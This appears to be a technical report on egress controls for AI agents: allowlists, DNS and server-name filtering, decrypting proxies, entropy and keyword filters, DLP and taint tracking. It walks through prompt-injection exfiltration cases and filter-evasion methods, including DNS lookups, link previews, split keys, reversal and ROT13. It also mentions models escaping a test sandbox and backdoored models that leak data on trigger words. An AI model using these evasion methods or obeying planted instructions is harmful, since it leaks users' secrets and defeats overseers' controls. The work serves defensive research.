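
Some mistakes make the filter fail without any error. For example, a company may route several networks through one central firewall, but by default the firewall applies its domain rules only to traffic from its own network, so agents in the other networks bypass the allowlist. AWS supplies a test script, worth running from every network that has agents, that tries two permitted sites and two forbidden ones.

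AWS says the design allows a different list for each customer or even each run, but this may take more work than it sounds. AWS's *Network architecture*, the documentation for a sample coding-agent platform, describes a setting where developers list the domains a code project needs. The platform merges these lists into one that applies to every session, so an agent working on one project can reach any domain listed for another. Separate lists would apparently require separate networks.

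### One request at four levels

Suppose an agent loads `https://files.example.com/team-a/notes?key=abc123`. The "https" means the connection uses TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. TLS hides the request, but the agent's computer first has to find the server and connect to it, and those steps leave some information readable.

After the DNS lookup, the agent's computer connects to the server's numeric IP address and sends the server's name again, unencrypted, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). The server needs this name because one machine may host thousands of sites, each with its own certificate. The agent's computer sends the path and parameters only after the two computers have agreed on encryption keys.

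A filter can act at any of these steps, or a proxy can decrypt the request and read all of it.

| Level | Information visible | What it can enforce | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | The numeric address and port | Permit or block particular addresses | Which of several sites at one address the agent wants |
| DNS lookup | `files.example.com` | Refuse to look up unlisted names | Connections made directly to a numeric address |
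| Server name | `files.example.com`, as the agent's computer wrote it | Drop connections to unlisted names | False names, and everything after the host name |
| Decrypting proxy | The whole request | Rules about paths, methods, accounts and content | Traffic that doesn't pass through it, and secrets it doesn't recognize |

An allowlist of IP addresses works poorly for the web. The addresses of outside services change, as Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, which proposes a design for agents on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. Many sites also share an address, so a rule that permits one site permits every site at that address.

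Some cloud platforms therefore let administrators write network rules that use domain names instead of addresses. According to Podala Narasimha, Google's version handles at most 50 addresses per name, Microsoft warns that its version may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests a second from one group of programs, and Amazon's built-in rules for Kubernetes don't accept names. Address rules are still useful for blocking a few fixed destinations, such as the internal address that gives out cloud access keys.

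### Why a server-name filter can't inspect parameters

AWS's firewall can barely distinguish a request for `files.example.com/team-a/notes?key=abc123` from one for `files.example.com/help?page=2`. Both connections start with the readable name `files.example.com`, followed by encrypted data of slightly different lengths. The folder, account and API key are all in the encrypted part, so the firewall can't search for keys or limit the agent to one folder or account.

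AWS's *How do I configure my Network Firewall rules* explains that for unencrypted HTTP, the firewall reads the host name from the request. Few sites still use unencrypted HTTP, so the firewall usually relies on the server name instead.

The firewall has to let a connection begin before it can read that name, so a forbidden server can detect the attempt but doesn't receive the request. AWS warns against a stricter setting that drops the opening packets, because the name would then never arrive.

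A more serious weakness is that the agent's computer supplies the server name. An ordinary browser sends the true name, but a malicious script started by a misled agent might not. AWS's firewall filters by this name without checking it against the IP address, so traffic with a manipulated name could get through, as AWS acknowledges.

In November 2025, AWS (2025) announced a trial version of a proxy that protects against false domain names. A program sends its request to the proxy, which makes the connection itself, so it contacts the same domain it checks.

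### Name lookups need their own filter

The firewall doesn't cover DNS lookups made through AWS's own DNS service, because they take a different path out of the network. A lookup can carry data in the subdomain, so an agent could leak a secret to a domain even if the firewall blocks connections to it.

Claude Code had a leak of this kind in 2025. It ran some commands without asking the user because they seemed safe. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, another of Rehberger's posts, showed that some of these commands looked up host names, and that instructions planted in a file could make Claude Code send out an API key through those lookups. Rehberger reported the flaw, now CVE-2025-55284, on May 26, and Anthropic had fixed it by June 6. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates its severity 7.1 out of 10 and attributes it to an overly broad list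 of safe commands.

Rehberger had suggested taking the commands off that list, so that a person would have to approve each one. But a person might approve a harmless-looking network test without noticing the key in it. A DNS server that refuses to look up unlisted names would stop the leak without relying on a person to notice it.

AWS had a similar gap in its own product. AgentCore's tool for running code has a "Sandbox" mode. According to the security company BeyondTrust (2026), AWS originally advertised this mode as "complete isolation with no external access", but it still allowed public DNS lookups. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported that AWS considered this intended behavior and changed its documentation instead of issuing a patch. In the documentation, AWS now promises only "limited external network access". BeyondTrust later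 reported that AWS had closed the leak by April 22, 2026.

That change didn't cover private networks like the one in AWS's guide. An engineer writing on haitmg.pl ran the same test in each network mode and found on April 26 that DNS lookups could still carry data out of a private network unless its owner had added AWS's separate DNS filter. This was one person's test, but the result matches AWS's account of how lookups travel. The guide to agent browsers recommends the DNS filter but leaves it out of the main setup steps, so someone who followed only those steps would have a strict allowlist, but DNS lookups could still carry data out. AWS's broader guide puts the DNS filter in the first phase, before the firewall.

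The sample rules in Podala Narasimha's design have the same gap. They let an agent connect to only one outside host, the one that runs the model, but look up any domain name.

A DNS filter should also use an allowlist, because block lists often add harmful domains too late. The firewall is still necessary, because a program that already has a server's IP address can connect without a DNS lookup. The firewall should also block lookups sent to other DNS servers, since those never reach the filter.

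### Redirects

When a site returns a redirect, the browser normally follows it without input from the model. If the redirect leads to a different host, the browser opens a new connection and the firewall checks the new name. A network allowlist therefore needs no special rule for these redirects.

A check inside a page-loading tool can easily miss redirects. If the tool checks only the URL the model wrote and then passes it to software that follows redirects automatically, nothing checks the final address. The tool should stop at every redirect and check the new URL as if the model had written it. If its rules distinguish between parts of one host, such as different GitHub projects, it also has to check redirects between them. A server-name filter can't do this because the server name stays the same.

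Strict checks also break legitimate redirects, such as shortened links and logins that pass through another domain. A page on the allowlist may not display properly if it loads files from domains that aren't on the list. AWS notes that its documentation site, for example, loads files from `awsstatic.com` and `cloudfront.net`. As with `.amazonaws.com`, adding only the exact host that the page uses is safer.

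### An allowlist in the prompt

AWS's firewall can't block a request from a machine to itself, because the request doesn't pass through the firewall. For example, it would not have protected the concert assistant that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, which had a tool that could load any URL, including an administration page on the assistant's own machine.

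The researchers put the allowlist in the prompt, listing the permitted URLs and telling the model to refuse all others. They then planted a concert review claiming that the administration page had just been added to the list. Llama 3.3 70B loaded the page and gave the private details to the user in all ten trials. The other six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, never did.

Without the allowlist in its prompt, Llama had fallen for the attack in only six of ten trials. Adding the allowlist reduced GPT-oss 120B's failures from five to none. Each set of ten trials ran in a single conversation, so the trials weren't independent and the exact rates mean little. But a control whose effect depends this much on the model can't replace a control in the software. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application build each address from values it has checked, and that it reject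 local addresses and unsafe redirects.

### Link previews and other requests from outside

A firewall can't block a request that starts in someone else's network. Many people talk to agents through chat apps such as Slack and Telegram, where the chat company's server loads any link in a message to create a preview. If a misled agent writes a message with a link to an attacker's site and puts private data in the URL parameters, that server sends the data to the attacker when it loads the link.

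The agent's network carries only a message to the chat service, which has to be on the allowlist for the agent to work. The request to the attacker comes from the chat company's servers, and the user doesn't have to click anything.

Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, passed on Rehberger's advice that apps posting to Slack can turn off previews for their own messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* later found that OpenClaw, a popular agent that people use through messaging apps, was still exposed to this problem by default on Telegram. One line in its settings file turns the previews off. The user might still click the link, so a stricter setup would also remove links to domains that aren't on the allowlist before sending the message, as Salesforce now does in Agentforce's replies.

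Data can also leave through the model. An agent whose model runs on an outside company's servers has to send that company everything in its context, so Podala Narasimha counts the model's address as a risk that network rules can't remove. The best remedy is to keep secrets out of the context.

Agents can also get out through other permitted services. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had reached the internet from a sandbox meant to isolate them. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) reports that the models got out through network access the sandbox permitted.

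### Decrypting the traffic

To read a whole request, a proxy must intercept the encrypted connection. It presents itself to the agent as the destination site, decrypts the request, checks it, and sends it to the real site over a second encrypted connection. The proxy's certificates come from the company's own certificate authority, and an administrator must first configure the agent's computer to trust that authority.

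Decryption makes much finer rules possible. GitHub Next's *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, a filter for coding agents, uses it to permit only certain paths on a site. AWS's firewall can decrypt requests and search them for passwords or personal data, and its new proxy can apply rules to paths and methods. A company that already has a decrypting proxy for its staff can use it for agents too. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports proxy configuration* (2026) describes how to route the agent's browser through such a proxy.

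Decryption often breaks programs. AWS's *Control where your AI agents can browse with Chrome enterprise policies* (2026) explains that connections to a company's internal sites fail when the browser doesn't trust the private authority that issued their certificates. A decrypting proxy presents a private certificate for every site, so an agent whose browser doesn't trust the proxy's authority would be cut off from the whole web. AWS's browser now lets administrators add the authority, but a coding agent may use a dozen other programs, some of which keep their own lists of trusted authorities. A few accept only one particular certificate and work only if the proxy doesn't decrypt their traffic. A developer, or the agent itself, may also turn off certificate checks to stop the errors, but that would let anyone on the route impersonate the site.

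The proxy also handles passwords, login cookies and documents in readable form, so an intruder who took it over could collect them all. This is a strong objection to decrypting employees' traffic, which includes their banking and medical appointments. The objection is weaker for a network used only by agents, because nobody does personal browsing there. An agent that reads its user's mail would still expose that mail to the proxy.

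Finally, the proxy may encrypt its own connection to the site less well than the browser would have. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) found that interception had reduced the security of 97% of the intercepted connections to Firefox's update servers, 32% of those to a group of online shops and 54% of those to Cloudflare. Much of the software responsible was antivirus programs on people's own computers, and products have changed since 2017, so the figures don't predict how AWS's firewall would do. They are still a good reason to test a proxy's outgoing connections before trusting it with an agent's passwords.

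Newer filters built for agents have flaws too. Smalley (2026) reported in October, in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, that the security company AIR had found a way past the network filter in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running agents' code. At the time, Vercel had no patch, and AIR knew of no real attacks that used the flaw.

A company can check paths and parameters without decrypting traffic by setting rules in the browser, which has the full URL before it encrypts the request. AWS's agent browser now accepts Chrome's enterprise policies, which administrators already use to control which pages employees can visit and what they can download. These rules don't cover scripts that the agent runs outside the browser.

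For those scripts, decryption is most useful on the few permitted hosts where the path or the account determines who receives the data, such as GitHub or a file-storage service. For a site like Wikipedia, the server name is enough if the main worry is a leak to an attacker's server. Decrypting traffic only to those few hosts breaks fewer programs and exposes fewer passwords than decrypting everything, but someone has to maintain a second list of hosts to decrypt.

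## The Silent Egress experiment: allowlist, address filter and parameter inspection compared

A proxy that decrypts an agent's requests still needs a rule for recognizing private data in them. In February 2026, Lan and colleagues tested two such rules, a keyword filter and an entropy filter, against a planted instruction to leak an API key. They also tested an allowlist and a filter for suspicious addresses, and no key got past any of the four controls.

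The attack was easy to block, though, so the four zeros don't show that the four filters are equally strong. The allowlist would also have stopped harder versions of the attack, as long as they sent the data to an unlisted domain. The other three filters have gaps that an attacker could find just by reading their rules.

### 480 attempts to steal a key

The agent used qwen2.5:7b, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Its context held the API key, and the developer's instructions explained only how to call tools.

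The researchers hid the malicious instructions in the title, meta description, body text or link text of the page the agent had to summarize. They delivered the page directly or through redirects, and told the agent to send the key whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

The agent sent data to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%). Redirects made almost no difference to this rate. The agent sent data less often when told to send the key in pieces (185 of 240 runs) than when told to send it whole (238 of 240). In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer contained no sign of the leak.

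The 88% is high partly because the setup favored the attacker, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. The key was already in the context, and nothing told the model to protect it. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran a similar attack on 28 models, but the agent first had to look up the secret in a company database. Success rates ranged from 0% to 72%, and 23 of the models leaked the secret less than 10% of the time.

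The attack's wording also greatly affects the leak rate. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested qwen2.5:7b with a policy that forbade sharing the secret. The model leaked it in 10% of runs when the attack was plainly worded, and in 62.5% when the attack presented the secret as a routine part of a request, such as a required checksum. GPT-4o's rate rose from 0% to 40%. These models are all older than the ones in current agents, so none of the rates is much help in estimating how often a current agent would leak.

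### Results with each defense

Lan and colleagues compared the defenses using only the simplest attack, which they ran 30 times against each. The attack put its instructions in the body text, used no redirect and sent the key whole.

| Defense | Rule | Runs that tried to send the key | Runs that leaked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30 | 30 (100%) |
| Hardened prompt | Tells the model never to follow instructions from web content | 20 | 20 (66.7%) |
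| Marked-off content | Puts page text inside tags labeled as untrusted | 30 | 30 (100%) |
| Both of these | | 17 | 17 (56.7%) |
| Allowlist | Permits four hosts | 30 | 0 |
| Address filter | Blocks numeric addresses, eight domain endings and five path words | 25 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | Blocks URLs that contain words such as `secret` or `token` | 7 | 0 |
| Entropy filter | Blocks parameters that look random | 0 | 0 |
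| Everything together | | 0 | 0 |

The prompt defenses did badly, which supports placing the rule outside the model. But the test is less useful for choosing among the four filters.

**The allowlist** contained three of an imaginary company's own hosts and `example.com`, and it compared whole host names. The researchers put the attacker's server at `evil-collector.net` because that name was plainly not on the list. The zero result therefore follows from the rule, and Rahman and Kim likewise say that their own allowlist's zeros hold "by construction". This is still a strength, because the list would have blocked the key in any encoding or number of pieces. But the test left out the cases where allowlists fail, such as an attacker's account on a permitted service.

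The experiment also didn't show how much an allowlist can restrict legitimate use. The agent tried to send the key in all 30 runs, so it must have read the attacker's page each time. The allowlist apparently didn't apply to the automatic preview that loaded the page. Applying it there would have blocked the attack earlier, but it would also have blocked nearly every page a user might want summarized.

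**The address filter** appears in the paper as "redirect detection", but it doesn't follow redirects and the test had none. It blocks numeric addresses, endings such as `.xyz` and `.top`, and paths that contain "exfil", "collect", "steal", "leak" or "dump". `evil-collector.net` has an ordinary ending, so the filter probably blocked the attack only because it sent the key to a path called `/collect`. An attacker could rename the path `/search` and get through. The filter would also block any online shop that lists its products under `/collections/`.

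The keyword filter has a similar problem. The paper's example key, `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, contains two of the forbidden terms, but real keys are mostly random characters and rarely include the word "secret". The list also contains "auth", so the filter would block every page under `/author/`.

The number of attempts is also odd, falling from 30 with the allowlist to 7 with the keyword filter and none with the entropy filter. These filters act only after the model has written a request, so they shouldn't change how often it first tries to send the key.

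Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes encoded the key, which hid it from the keyword filter. But an encoded key would have reached the attacker and counted as a leak, and there were no leaks. They also suggest that the model avoided random-looking text while the entropy filter was on, but they don't describe how the model could have known about the filter. More likely, something else differed between the runs, such as how the software counted attempts.

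The keyword filter's zero is therefore based on seven blocked requests. A filter that missed a quarter of all attempts would still block seven in a row about 13% of the time. The entropy filter's zero is based on no requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether it works.

### Working through the entropy rule

Shannon entropy measures how many different characters a text uses and how evenly it uses them. A random key tends to use many characters about equally often, while ordinary words repeat a few, so a high score may indicate a key. The formula is

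H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the text that consists of character i. The result is in bits per character. A text that repeats one character scores 0, and a text that uses 16 characters equally often scores 4. The filter blocks any parameter longer than 10 characters that scores above 4.0.

The example key has 20 characters. "E" and the underscore appear three times each, a share of 0.15, and the other 14 characters appear once each, a share of 0.05. The entropy is therefore

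2 × 0.15 × log₂(1/0.15) + 14 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) = 0.82 + 3.03 = 3.85

This is below 4.0, so the filter would have let the paper's own example key through.

A text with n different characters can score at most log₂ n, so a score above 4.0 takes at least 17 different characters. A value of 16 characters or fewer can never reach it. Hexadecimal text, which writes data with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, can't reach it at any length, and many real keys are hexadecimal. Here is how the rule treats some other parameters:

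| Parameter | Characters | Entropy | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SECRET_API_KEY_12345` | 20 | 3.85 | Permits |
| The same key written backwards | 20 | 3.85 | Permits |
| The same key in hexadecimal | 40 | 2.66 | Permits |
| The same key in Base64, a common encoding | 28 | 4.09 | Blocks |
| `SECR`, a piece of the key | 4 | 2.00 | Permits, as too short to check |
| A 16-digit card number | 16 | At most 3.32 | Permits |
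| `weather+in+paris+tomorrow` | 25 | 3.54 | Permits |
| `cheap+flights+from+london+to+new+york+in+december` | 49 | 4.06 | Blocks |

The filter permits the key and blocks the search for flights. Many other long searches would also score too high, because long English text averages a little over 4 bits per character. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would block the key, but also the question about the weather.

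The rule catches most long keys that mix uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits, but short texts have too few characters for a reliable score. *Measuring Privacy Leakage for IDS Rules* (2013) found that entropy reliably separates random data in Base64 from plain text only when there are at least 100 bytes to measure. Many keys and almost all passwords are shorter than that.

### How many legitimate requests would the filters block?

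Lan and colleagues report a false positive rate of zero, meaning that the agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs with harmless pages. This shows that the planted instructions caused the leaks. It doesn't measure how often a filter would block a legitimate request, because the agent only had to summarize a page, which required no further requests.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) argues that the rate would be high for filters that look for encoded data. The paper studies models that an attacker has secretly trained to steal data. When a user's question contains certain ordinary words, such as "OBS" and "Twitch" in a question about video streaming, the model looks up the user's stored personal details, encodes them in Base64 and sends them in what looks like a documentation search. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time.

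Zhang and Pei argue that a filter can't reliably pick out such requests, because ordinary applications routinely encode their parameters and the attacker can choose any encoding. The argument is convincing, since session numbers, tracking codes and signed links all look like encoded data, but they didn't measure false positives. They also recommend flagging Base64-like parameters and limiting parameter entropy, which is in tension with their argument, and they didn't test either measure.

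People who search code for leaked keys have had this problem for years. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) found that entropy often fails to separate real secrets from false positives. *SantaCoder* (2023), a report on training a code-writing model, describes entropy detectors that flagged readable paths and URLs as secrets even after the team adjusted the threshold. Such errors are a particular problem for an egress filter, which constantly inspects URLs.

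Better scanners also look at the surrounding text. According to *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a random-looking string is much more likely to be a credential if it follows a name such as `apiKey`. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) combined an entropy threshold of 3.5 with rules about context and company-specific key formats. On 198 values from real websites, the scanner found 80%, and 87% of what it flagged was correct.

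That would be a good result for someone auditing a website, who can check each finding by hand. An egress filter would do worse with the same rules, because secrets, like malicious sites, are rare in an agent's traffic. An attacker can also name the parameter `page` instead of `apiKey`.

### Looking for the exact secret

A company knows its own keys, so a filter can search for those exact strings instead of anything that looks like a key. This should cause few false positives, since a long random key almost never appears in a request by chance.

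Rahman and Kim built such a filter and then attacked it by telling GPT-4o to disguise the secret. The filter lowered the success rate of these attacks from 56.7% to just 50% because it matched only the undisguised secret, and writing the secret backwards worked every time.

The researchers then improved the filter so that it undid reversal, decoded hexadecimal and Base64, and removed inserted spaces or hyphens before searching. This stopped all of those attacks, but ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, got past the improved filter in every run. The filter could be made to decode ROT13 too, but an attacker could then choose another code that the model can write. Neither reversal nor ROT13 changes a text's entropy, so an entropy filter wouldn't help against either.

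Exact matching is still worth using for keys because it takes little compute and stops careless attacks. It is less useful for other private data, because a password made of ordinary words could appear in legitimate requests, and a company can't list every sentence in its files that would be harmful to leak.

### Sending the key in pieces

In an example from Lan and colleagues, the agent sends `SECR`, `ET_A`, `PI_K` and `EY_1` in separate requests. No piece contains a forbidden keyword or is long enough for the entropy rule to check. The pieces contain only 16 of the key's 20 characters, so the attacker would have to guess the rest.

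The paper concludes that splitting a key across several requests gets past simple data loss prevention. This follows from the filters' rules, but the researchers never ran the split attack with the filters on. Their evidence is a drop in Leak@1, the share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data. It fell from 96.7% for whole keys to 26.3% for split ones, which they describe as a 73% reduction.

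The figures for split keys can't be right. Any run that leaks in its first request has also leaked within its first three, so Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1. Yet the paper reports a Leak@3 of 15.8%, which is lower than its Leak@1. That figure also seems too low because the paper counts even a fragment of the key as a leak, and 77% of the split runs sent something to the attacker. The software may have failed to detect many of the fragments, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

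Splitting also makes the attack less reliable, because the model has to track which pieces it has sent and the attacker needs all or nearly all of them. Lan and colleagues define a completion rate for this but report no figure for it in their results.

### Keeping a total for each session

As one remedy, Lan and colleagues propose examining all of a session's requests together and limiting how many an agent can make. A limit on the total amount of text would stop an agent from sending out a whole customer database. It wouldn't protect a key, because the example key is less than half as long as the flight search above.

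A more selective limit counts only suspicious text. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a design from Metere's company, Enclawed, in which each destination has a budget that refills over time. Base64 text uses up to 6 bits of the budget per character, so the example key in that encoding would use up to 168 bits. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

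An attacker can create any number of subdomains, so the budget would have to apply to the registrable domain. A plain piece such as `SECR` might also use none of the budget, since it doesn't look encoded. Metere aims to make leaks too slow to be useful rather than to stop them all, because an agent can always reveal one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

Another approach compares what the agent writes with the secret itself. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, trained a small model to estimate how much better each answer matches the real secret than 16 decoys. The system adds up these scores over a conversation and blocks the agent when the total reaches 10 bits. One answer can add at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, so reaching the limit takes at least three answers.

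In 50 invented conversations in which an agent slowly revealed a secret, this system caught 90% of the leaks. The best check that looked at each answer separately caught 12%. Most of the leaks the system missed were in conversations that ended before the total got high enough. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation.

The system's main limitation as an egress control is that it reads the agent's answers but not its tool calls, which include its web requests. Chauhan and Revankar recommend extending it to tool calls but haven't tested this.

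### Tracking which data influenced a request

Lan and colleagues' other main proposal is to track where data came from. The software would mark everything from a web page as untrusted, and any request that the page influenced would inherit the mark. The software could then block the request, ask the user or record it for later. Encoding or splitting a secret wouldn't remove the mark, because the rule depends on where the request came from, not what it looks like.

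Microsoft researchers had already built a system of this kind, FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). It gives each piece of data two labels, one for who may see it and one for whether its source is trusted. When the model reads several pieces together, its output gets the strictest combination of their labels. In the eBay attack, the key would be labelled secret and the page untrusted. Any request the model wrote after reading both would be labelled secret and untrusted, and a fixed policy could refuse to send it to an outside site.

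The same policy would also refuse almost everything the agent tried to do after reading a web page, including a harmless follow-up search. FIDES avoids some of these refusals by storing the page under a name, such as `page1`, without showing its text to the main model. A second model, which has no tools, can read the page and return an answer in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted instructions. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more when both ran on OpenAI's o1. When the researchers turned the policies off, the extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

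Rahman and Kim tried a simpler separation on a small Llama model. One copy of the model chose the actions but had no access to the page, and another summarized the page but had no access to the secret. None of the 80 reworded attacks succeeded, and nine of ten summaries were still good. But summarizing is an easy case, because the agent's next action doesn't depend on what the page says. Strict separation could make an agent much less useful if it has to follow links between pages, since it must use each page's content to choose the next step.

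*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of these systems, describes newer ones that track influence in finer detail. One is NeuroTaint, presented in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026). It checks whether a request is similar in meaning to something the agent read earlier, even if the words have changed. If it finds no match, it replaces the earlier text with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have made the request.

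Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with FIDES on 400 scenarios of their own. In half of them, outside data actually influenced a later action.

| | False alarms (of 200) | Missed cases (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | 106 | 92 |
| NeuroTaint | 16 | 13 |

Most of FIDES's false alarms came from treating any action that followed an outside source as influenced by it. NeuroTaint also caught all 15 cases in which the evidence was spread over several fragments, while FIDES caught 40% of them. However, NeuroTaint works from logs after the agent has finished, so a company could use it to discover that a key had leaked and replace the key, but not to stop the request that leaked it.

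## Enterprise data loss prevention: false alarms, evasion and cost to users

The keyword and entropy filters that Lan and colleagues tested are simple forms of data loss prevention (DLP). Companies have used DLP for years to look for sensitive data in employees' mail, files and web traffic, and to warn about it or block it. Nobody seems to have published a field measurement of how well DLP works on AI agents' traffic, so the evidence has to come from its use with people. DLP catches many of their careless mistakes, but it can raise more alarms than staff can read, and it often fails to stop people who try to get past it.

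### How DLP recognizes sensitive data

The oldest method is to search for text in a known format. For payment cards, the simplest pattern is 16 digits in a row, which also matches many order numbers and tracking codes. Card numbers have a built-in check, the Luhn checksum, that lets software rule out most of these. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. A valid card number has a total divisible by 10.

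One example is 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that payment companies publish for testing. Doubling the 4 and seven of the 1s gives 8 + 14 = 22. The other eight 1s bring the total to 30, so the number passes. If the last digit were a 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

One random number in ten still passes by chance, so a warehouse that emails 5,000 16-digit order numbers a day would set off about 500 false alarms. *Cutting out false positive lexical expression qualifiers*, a page by the email security vendor Fortra, uses the same confusion to explain false positives and adds that someone has to investigate every DLP event. Requiring a word such as "expires" near the number removes many of the remaining false alarms.

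Fingerprinting looks for copies of particular documents. The software cuts each protected document into short overlapping runs of words and stores a code for each run. With runs of three words, "The merger closes on 14 March" gives four: "the merger closes", "merger closes on", "closes on 14" and "on 14 March". If an outgoing message contains enough of the same runs, the software flags it. But "The merger will close on 14 March" shares only one run with the original, and "The two companies combine in mid-March" shares none. *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments* (2022), a survey of DLP research, lists modified text as a weakness even of a version designed to tolerate small changes.

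Fingerprints also protect only documents that someone has registered. According to TechTarget's *DLP in the GenAI Era*, security teams often lack a clear view of the data their company holds.

A trained classifier can flag a document that nobody registered. *Machine Learning Sets New Standard for Data Loss Prevention* (2012), a vendor's white paper, describes the usual procedure, in which a company gives the software examples of sensitive and ordinary documents and the software builds a statistical profile of how they differ. *Automated Big Text Security Classification* (2016) applies this to each paragraph separately, so people can still share the harmless parts of a sensitive document.

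The fourth method uses sensitivity labels, which are tags, such as "Confidential", that a person or program attaches to a file or email. A DLP rule acts on the tag without reading the text. This causes few mistakes if people label things correctly, but the tag usually isn't copied when someone pastes a paragraph into a new message. The other three methods need readable text, so on encrypted web traffic they depend on a decrypting proxy or on software installed on the employee's computer.

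When DLP flags data as sensitive, it can log the event, warn the sender or block the transfer. *Actions Need to Be Taken to Improve the Data Loss Prevention Solution* (2024), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes three components of the DLP system at the IRS, the US tax agency. One monitors and blocks outgoing transmissions, another warns employees who are about to send unprotected data, and a third scans stored files.

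### A classifier with few errors in the laboratory

*Text Classification for Data Loss Prevention* (Hart, Manadhata and Johnson, 2011) describes a classifier for detecting a company's sensitive documents, trained and tested on collections that included confidential documents published on WikiLeaks. In every test it missed fewer than 3% of the sensitive documents, and fewer than 1% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The paper also presents a training method to keep false alarms low on text unrelated to the company.

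Real leaked documents make this a better test than invented secrets would. But as with reputation scores, a much larger share of the alarms would be false in ordinary office traffic, where leaks are rare. The test also used documents, which give the classifier far more text than a search query or a URL parameter would.

### Alarm counts in real deployments

In 2023, the IRS component that blocks transmissions recorded 95,491 incidents, or about 260 a day. The component that warns employees recorded 158,077, and the scans of stored files found 191,166. The combined total was 27% higher than in 2022. TIGTA doesn't report how many of these incidents were real, so the rise could reflect more mistakes by staff, wider coverage or more false alarms.

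In an earlier audit, TIGTA tested the part of the IRS's system that monitors email. The system generally blocked common types of personal data as designed, and IRS staff had reviewed the potential incidents it flagged and resolved them correctly.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, had much more trouble. FDIC OIG (2016), an audit by the agency's inspector general, lists the DLP tool among the ways the agency finds security incidents. But according to American Banker's *FDIC Could Have Avoided Data Breaches, IG Says* (2016), software that tracked downloads of sensitive data flagged more than 600,000 possible violations between September 2015 and February 2016, and the agency had assigned one person to review them. Working full time, that person would have had about six seconds for each. The agency did not examine most of the alarms about removable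 drives.

The most quoted figure on false alarms, 99%, comes from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). The researchers interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centers, the teams that review a company's security alarms. The figure is one analyst's estimate, and it concerns security alarms in general, not DLP. In a separate survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms. One respondent found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts, and another found 50 in every 200. The participants were not a random sample, and most of the centers were in the security industry.

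Larger samples also suggest that false alarms are a widespread problem. *The cost of false positives in DSPM* (Cohen, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, in which 73% of respondents named false positives as their leading challenge. Cohen's company sells software for finding sensitive data. By contrast, Alahmadi and colleagues cite an earlier interview study in which analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem.

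Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a false alarm. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that most of their unwanted alarms were "benign triggers", where the software correctly detected what its rule described but the activity was legitimate. In DLP, an alarm about a payroll clerk sending real salaries to the company's payroll provider is a benign trigger, while one about an order number mistaken for a card number is a detection error. The sender sees both as false positives, but a better card detector fixes only the detection error. Preventing the payroll alarm requires a rule that specifies who may send which data where.

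A rule that raises false alarms can be hard to remove. One center had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale raised an alarm for SQL injection. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off because they still needed it to detect real attacks.

The volume of alerts alone can make human review impractical. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts over four years, or about 79,000 a day, from a center that protects a supercomputing site at the University of Illinois. Yang (2024) counts 227 reports of real attacks at that site in 20 years. A DLP rule that is too broad creates the same kind of queue, though these were not DLP alerts.

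Human reviewers also make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 employees of a security center to judge real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% correctly but could rarely justify their decisions correctly. A company that sends every doubtful request to a reviewer should therefore expect some wrong decisions, even when the reviewer isn't tired.

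### Surveys that DLP vendors paid for

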